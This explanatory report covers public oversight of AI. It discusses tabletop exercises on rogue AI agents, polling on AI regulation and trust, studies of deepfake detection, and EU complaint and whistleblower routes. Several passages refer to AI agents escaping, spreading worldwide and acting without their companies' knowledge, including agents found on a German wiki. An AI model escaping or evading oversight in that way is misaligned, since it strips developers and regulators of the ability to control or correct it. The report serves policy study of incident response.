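Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a crisis, are a cheap way to find a missing phone number, two agencies that each think the other is in charge, or a necessary power that nobody has. They are much weaker evidence of how people would behave in a real crisis. Participants in a two-hour exercise are rested, and they won't lose their jobs for shutting down the wrong data centre. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a hacking test did not need to stop, but in an exercise about rogue agents they would have known from the start that the alert mattered.

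The organisers' choice of scenario can also affect what players conclude. RAND's players concluded that a rogue agent might be nearly impossible to stop, but in their scenario it had already spread around the world. Players also tend to ask for many capabilities when they aren't given a budget.

Some of these problems can be fixed. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley reports that companies that run such exercises advise deciding beforehand what would count as success, measuring things like response time, and adding obstacles such as failed tools. One consultant has put a team under strain by announcing that its chief information officer is stuck in a lift. The organisers of the London exercise could call the cloud company unannounced at 2 a.m. and time how long it takes to reach someone who can suspend an account. They could then have that person actually suspend a harmless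 test account.

### From lessons to changes

Some exercises have led to action. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts took part in the four-hour exercise, and the agency promised a playbook by the end of the year, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. The playbook, published in January 2025, explains how companies and agencies can share information voluntarily. This helps early in a crisis, but the playbook gives nobody the power to order a shutdown.

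Real incidents seem to have moved the British government faster. After the summer's escapes, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He did not say how the money would be split or when the response capability would be ready. He also disclosed an incident at the AI Security Institute, which stopped the relevant work, investigated, published the results and began tightening its controls.

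It is hard to tell whether the United States has fixed the weaknesses that RAND's players found in 2025. In a later series of seven games that ended in April 2026, former federal officials and others faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited public anger about AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that they again struggled to establish in time who was responsible, and found serious gaps in coordination between federal and state governments. The scenario was different, so this doesn't prove that nothing had improved. RAND has said it may rerun the rogue-agent scenario with some of the missing capabilities in place, which would show whether they help. A government could rerun a scenario each year with its real capabilities and publish how many of the previous year's gaps it had closed.

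## What the public knows, trusts and can do

Emergency plans, inspectors and testing centres cost public money, and politicians often use polls to learn whether voters would support the spending. The polls cover three questions that are easy to confuse: what people want done about AI, whom they trust to do it, and what they can do themselves.

### What people want done

In a 2025 Gallup survey of American adults, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. The figure was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. Gallup didn't ask which rules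 people had in mind.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a later, more specific survey of 1,690 American adults, conducted on 18 and 19 June 2026. It found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. However, the published answer options ranged from strong support to strong opposition, with none for people who were unsure. When the same survey asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% chose an option saying they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The 89% therefore probably includes many people who lean towards review without having thought much about it.

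Pollsters can test whether such support is shallow by informing people before asking them. In August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave respondents a briefing that described how some AI programs had made flawed decisions or treated groups unfairly. Afterwards, 79% wanted AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use, and 78% wanted the government to be able to audit those already in use, according to the University of Maryland, which runs the programme. The figures were almost the same in 2024, at 81% and 77%, so these views seem fairly stable, though a briefing about failures may push people towards regulation.

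Europeans give similar answers to vaguer questions. In a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published in February 2025, 84% agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. HTN, a health technology news site, reports a more recent European survey in which 80% favoured careful regulation of AI and 15% favoured development without restrictions. Few people would argue for careless regulation, so these results are little help in judging which rules Europeans would accept.

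### Whom they trust to do it

People can support government powers over AI and still have little confidence in the government. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Respondents said how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Confidence was equally low in both (Pew Research Center, 2026).

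| Confidence | In the government to regulate AI | In companies to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 5% | 8% |
| Some | 20% | 25% |
| Not too much | 41% | 38% |
| None | 26% | 21% |
| Not sure | 7% | 6% |

The share of people with little or no confidence in the government rose from 62% in 2024 to 67%. Over the same period, Democrats went from being less sceptical than Republicans to being more sceptical. Some of this distrust probably reflects people's opinion of whoever is in office, and might change with the next election.

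People can consistently want a power to exist and doubt that officials will use it well. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in a disagreement over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Only 9% thought that the rules AI companies propose for themselves are mainly meant to protect the public. Independent experts rate highest in these polls, but they now have access to the leading American companies only by invitation. An evaluator with a legal right of access would be closer to what people seem to want.

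### How wording changes the answer

In late 2025, Congress was considering whether to stop American states from regulating AI. TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, found that a large majority favored a single national policy, while the Institute for Family Studies, working with YouGov, found that a large majority opposed blocking the states. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, offered people more options in *The AI Safety Majority*.

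| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, 1,978 registered voters, 22–24 November 2025 | One national policy, or 50 states each setting their own | 71% national, 29% states |
| Institute for Family Studies, the same month | Support or oppose Congress using a military spending bill to block state rules | 19% support, 57% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | Several, including letting states act until Congress does | 16% would bar state rules; 70% would let states keep some authority |

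The same person could sincerely give the majority answer in all three polls, because they might prefer one national law but want their state to act until there is one. TechNet's forced choice didn't let people express that view, and TechNet later asked whether a "fragmented system" of state laws would make it harder to beat "adversaries like China". The Institute for Family Studies tied its question to a military spending bill, which some people may have disliked for other reasons. YouGov asked a plainer question in *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025), and no more than 30% of the 14,928 adults chose any one answer.

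Support for stricter rules in general seems harder to shift. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that in April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters still preferred stricter rules when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead. Politicians can reasonably rely on polls as evidence that voters generally want stricter rules, but not as a guide to the details of a particular bill.

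### Using AI without much preparation

In Pew's survey, 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for tasks at work. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use of AI at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is the widest survey of AI training. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024. Only 39% reported any AI training, and 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. The New Times reports that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI.

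Those last two figures don't show how often people skipped the check or what harm resulted, and some uses, such as suggesting a birthday message, don't need checking. The training figure also predates the EU's duty to support AI literacy, so training may have become more common since.

People are using AI more, but they don't say they know more about it. In March 2026, 45% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier. Among chatbot users in Pew's survey, 37% were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, and 46% were somewhat confident. But people who are good at getting answers from a chatbot may still fail to notice when those answers are wrong.

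### Can people recognise what AI has made?

Researchers have tested whether people can tell real images from AI-generated ones. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked 315 people to sort real faces from artificial ones. They were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. A second group of 219 people, who learned about common flaws and got feedback after every face, reached 59%. Roca and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, used a wider range of pictures and found slightly higher accuracy, 62%, among about 12,500 people who took an online quiz.

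Short lessons improve people's ability to spot AI-generated faces, but that ability is low to begin with. Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, gave some participants about five minutes of instruction on signs such as odd hairlines and misplaced teeth. People with ordinary face-recognition ability identified 31% of artificial faces without the lesson and 51% with it. Such lessons go out of date quickly because developers keep removing the flaws they teach people to look for.

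Artificial voices are somewhat easier to detect. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, Mai and colleagues (2023) found that 529 listeners identified artificial speech 73% of the time, and that hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Artificial text may be the hardest to detect. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) found that 4,600 people did barely better than chance at judging whether a person or a language model had written short personal profiles. They took a personal tone and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although a language model can easily produce both.

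Participants in these tests knew that some items were fake, and the fakes came from older systems than those in use now. Both facts suggest that people do worse in daily life. Even the 73% for voices would be little use on the telephone. Suppose someone detects 73% of fake callers, wrongly suspects 27% of real ones, and gets one fake call in every 100. For each fake they caught, they would suspect about 37 real callers. Hanging up and ringing back on a known number works much better and doesn't depend on recognising voices.

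Labels could spare people from guessing whether something was made by AI. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to meet the EU's labelling duties, which started in August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But a fraudster won't label a fake, and people who get used to labels may trust unlabelled material more. Labels also don't show whether content is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people believe it less, whether it was true or false.

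### Where to complain in the EU

Members of the public who spot fakes protect themselves, but to take part in oversight they also have to tell someone who can change the system. The EU now has three ways to reach its AI Office.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the Office supervises itself | No |
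| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build on another company's general-purpose model | The model maker's duties, including safety and incident reporting | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the companies | Breaches by model makers, or by makers of systems the Office supervises | Yes |

On its *AI Act Complaint Tool* page, the European Commission asks for the country, a detailed description and the complainant's identity. The Office gives each complaint a reference number, treats it confidentially and tells complainants if the matter is outside its remit. The other two routes suit people with inside knowledge. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that a company takes a commercial risk if it complains about its own supplier, because the supplier can gain access to the file.

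The Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool was already open when EU law began automatically protecting its users from retaliation on 2 August 2026. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says users should get an acknowledgement within seven working days and feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The EU protection may do little for staff in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. California's SB 53 protects some of those staff, but a federal bill introduced in May 2025 was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

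To send a complaint about an AI product to the right place under the *EU AI Act*, people need to know who made the product and who made the model it runs on. If ChatGPT breaks a rule, the complaint goes to the AI Office, because OpenAI made both. If a hotel's booking assistant runs on OpenAI's model but another company built the assistant, the complaint goes to a national authority. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to such an authority, which must take the complaint into account, but it doesn't guarantee the person a decision or a remedy. A rejected job applicant also has few grounds for complaint under the Act until the delayed duties for recruitment tools take effect.

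The complaint tool also excludes the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. The moderators who found OpenAI's agents on their German wiki were neither OpenAI's staff nor its business customers. They could have written to the Office informally, but none of the three routes was designed for outsiders who find an escaped agent. The Office needs reports from such people. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing. The Commission had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. A short public form for reporting suspected rogue agents would give the Office a second source.

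### How many people complain?

The European Commission's pages on the complaint tool and its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* give no figures on use. Complaints to two other EU bodies suggest what may happen. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024, and linked the rise to AI tools (Agence Europe). Only 133 were admissible. That was 23% more than in 2024, but the admissible share fell from about 19% to 5%. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, rose by 54% to nearly 3,500. Chatbots had been sending people there, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

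AI has made complaints easier to write, but finding the right office is no easier. The extra work is manageable if somebody plans for it. At half an hour each, sorting 2,725 complaints would take about 170 working days, less than a year's work for one person. Investigating the good ones would take far longer. The AI Office could publish how many complaints it receives, how many it accepts and how many lead to a correction, so people could judge whether complaining is worth the effort.

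### Refusing, appealing and suing

People can refuse to use AI, and in Pew's survey 51% of Americans didn't use chatbots. Of those, 45% gave distrust of the information as a major reason. But people can't refuse AI they don't notice, and 10% of all adults weren't sure whether they ever read the AI summaries above search results. Refusing to use AI also doesn't help someone whose bank or prospective employer has chosen the system.

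Appeals can correct a single decision. EU data protection law lets people ask for human review of some fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The reviewer may just accept the system's decision, so the review works better if the applicant can supply new information, for example that the system counted somebody else's debt as theirs.

Suing is slower and more expensive, but a court can force a company to produce evidence. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective AI can claim compensation without proving the maker was negligent. The directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not an unfair rejection by a recruitment tool. Four members of the European Parliament regret that the EU shelved its AI liability rules, according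 to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026).

### How much to ask of the public

Large majorities have wanted government testing of AI since at least 2024, but in that time the EU has delayed its high-risk rules and the US government has kept its main testing scheme voluntary. Some people think public demand makes governments build the capacity to oversee AI, and politicians do need some reason to pay for inspectors whose successes nobody sees. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* predicted that polling in contested districts would put pressure on lawmakers to support new rules. But respondents can agree with a proposal without giving anything up, so pollsters could learn more by asking what people would give up for it, or whether it would change their vote.

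Others argue that individuals should not carry a burden that belongs to companies and regulators. A poll in Fortune (2026) found 68% of Americans felt they were facing the AI transition alone. The poll was about jobs, but the complaint applies to oversight too. A person who has to detect fakes, identify a system's maker and find the right authority is doing work that a company could do once for all its customers. Campaigns that tell the public to "spot the deepfake" can also shift blame to victims, much as Green feared oversight rules would shift it to front-line staff.

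The second view is stronger on detection, since the tests show that most people can't do it reliably. But regulators depend on the public to learn what isn't in the companies' own records. Companies could make that much easier by stating in every automated decision that an AI system was involved, who made it and where to complain.
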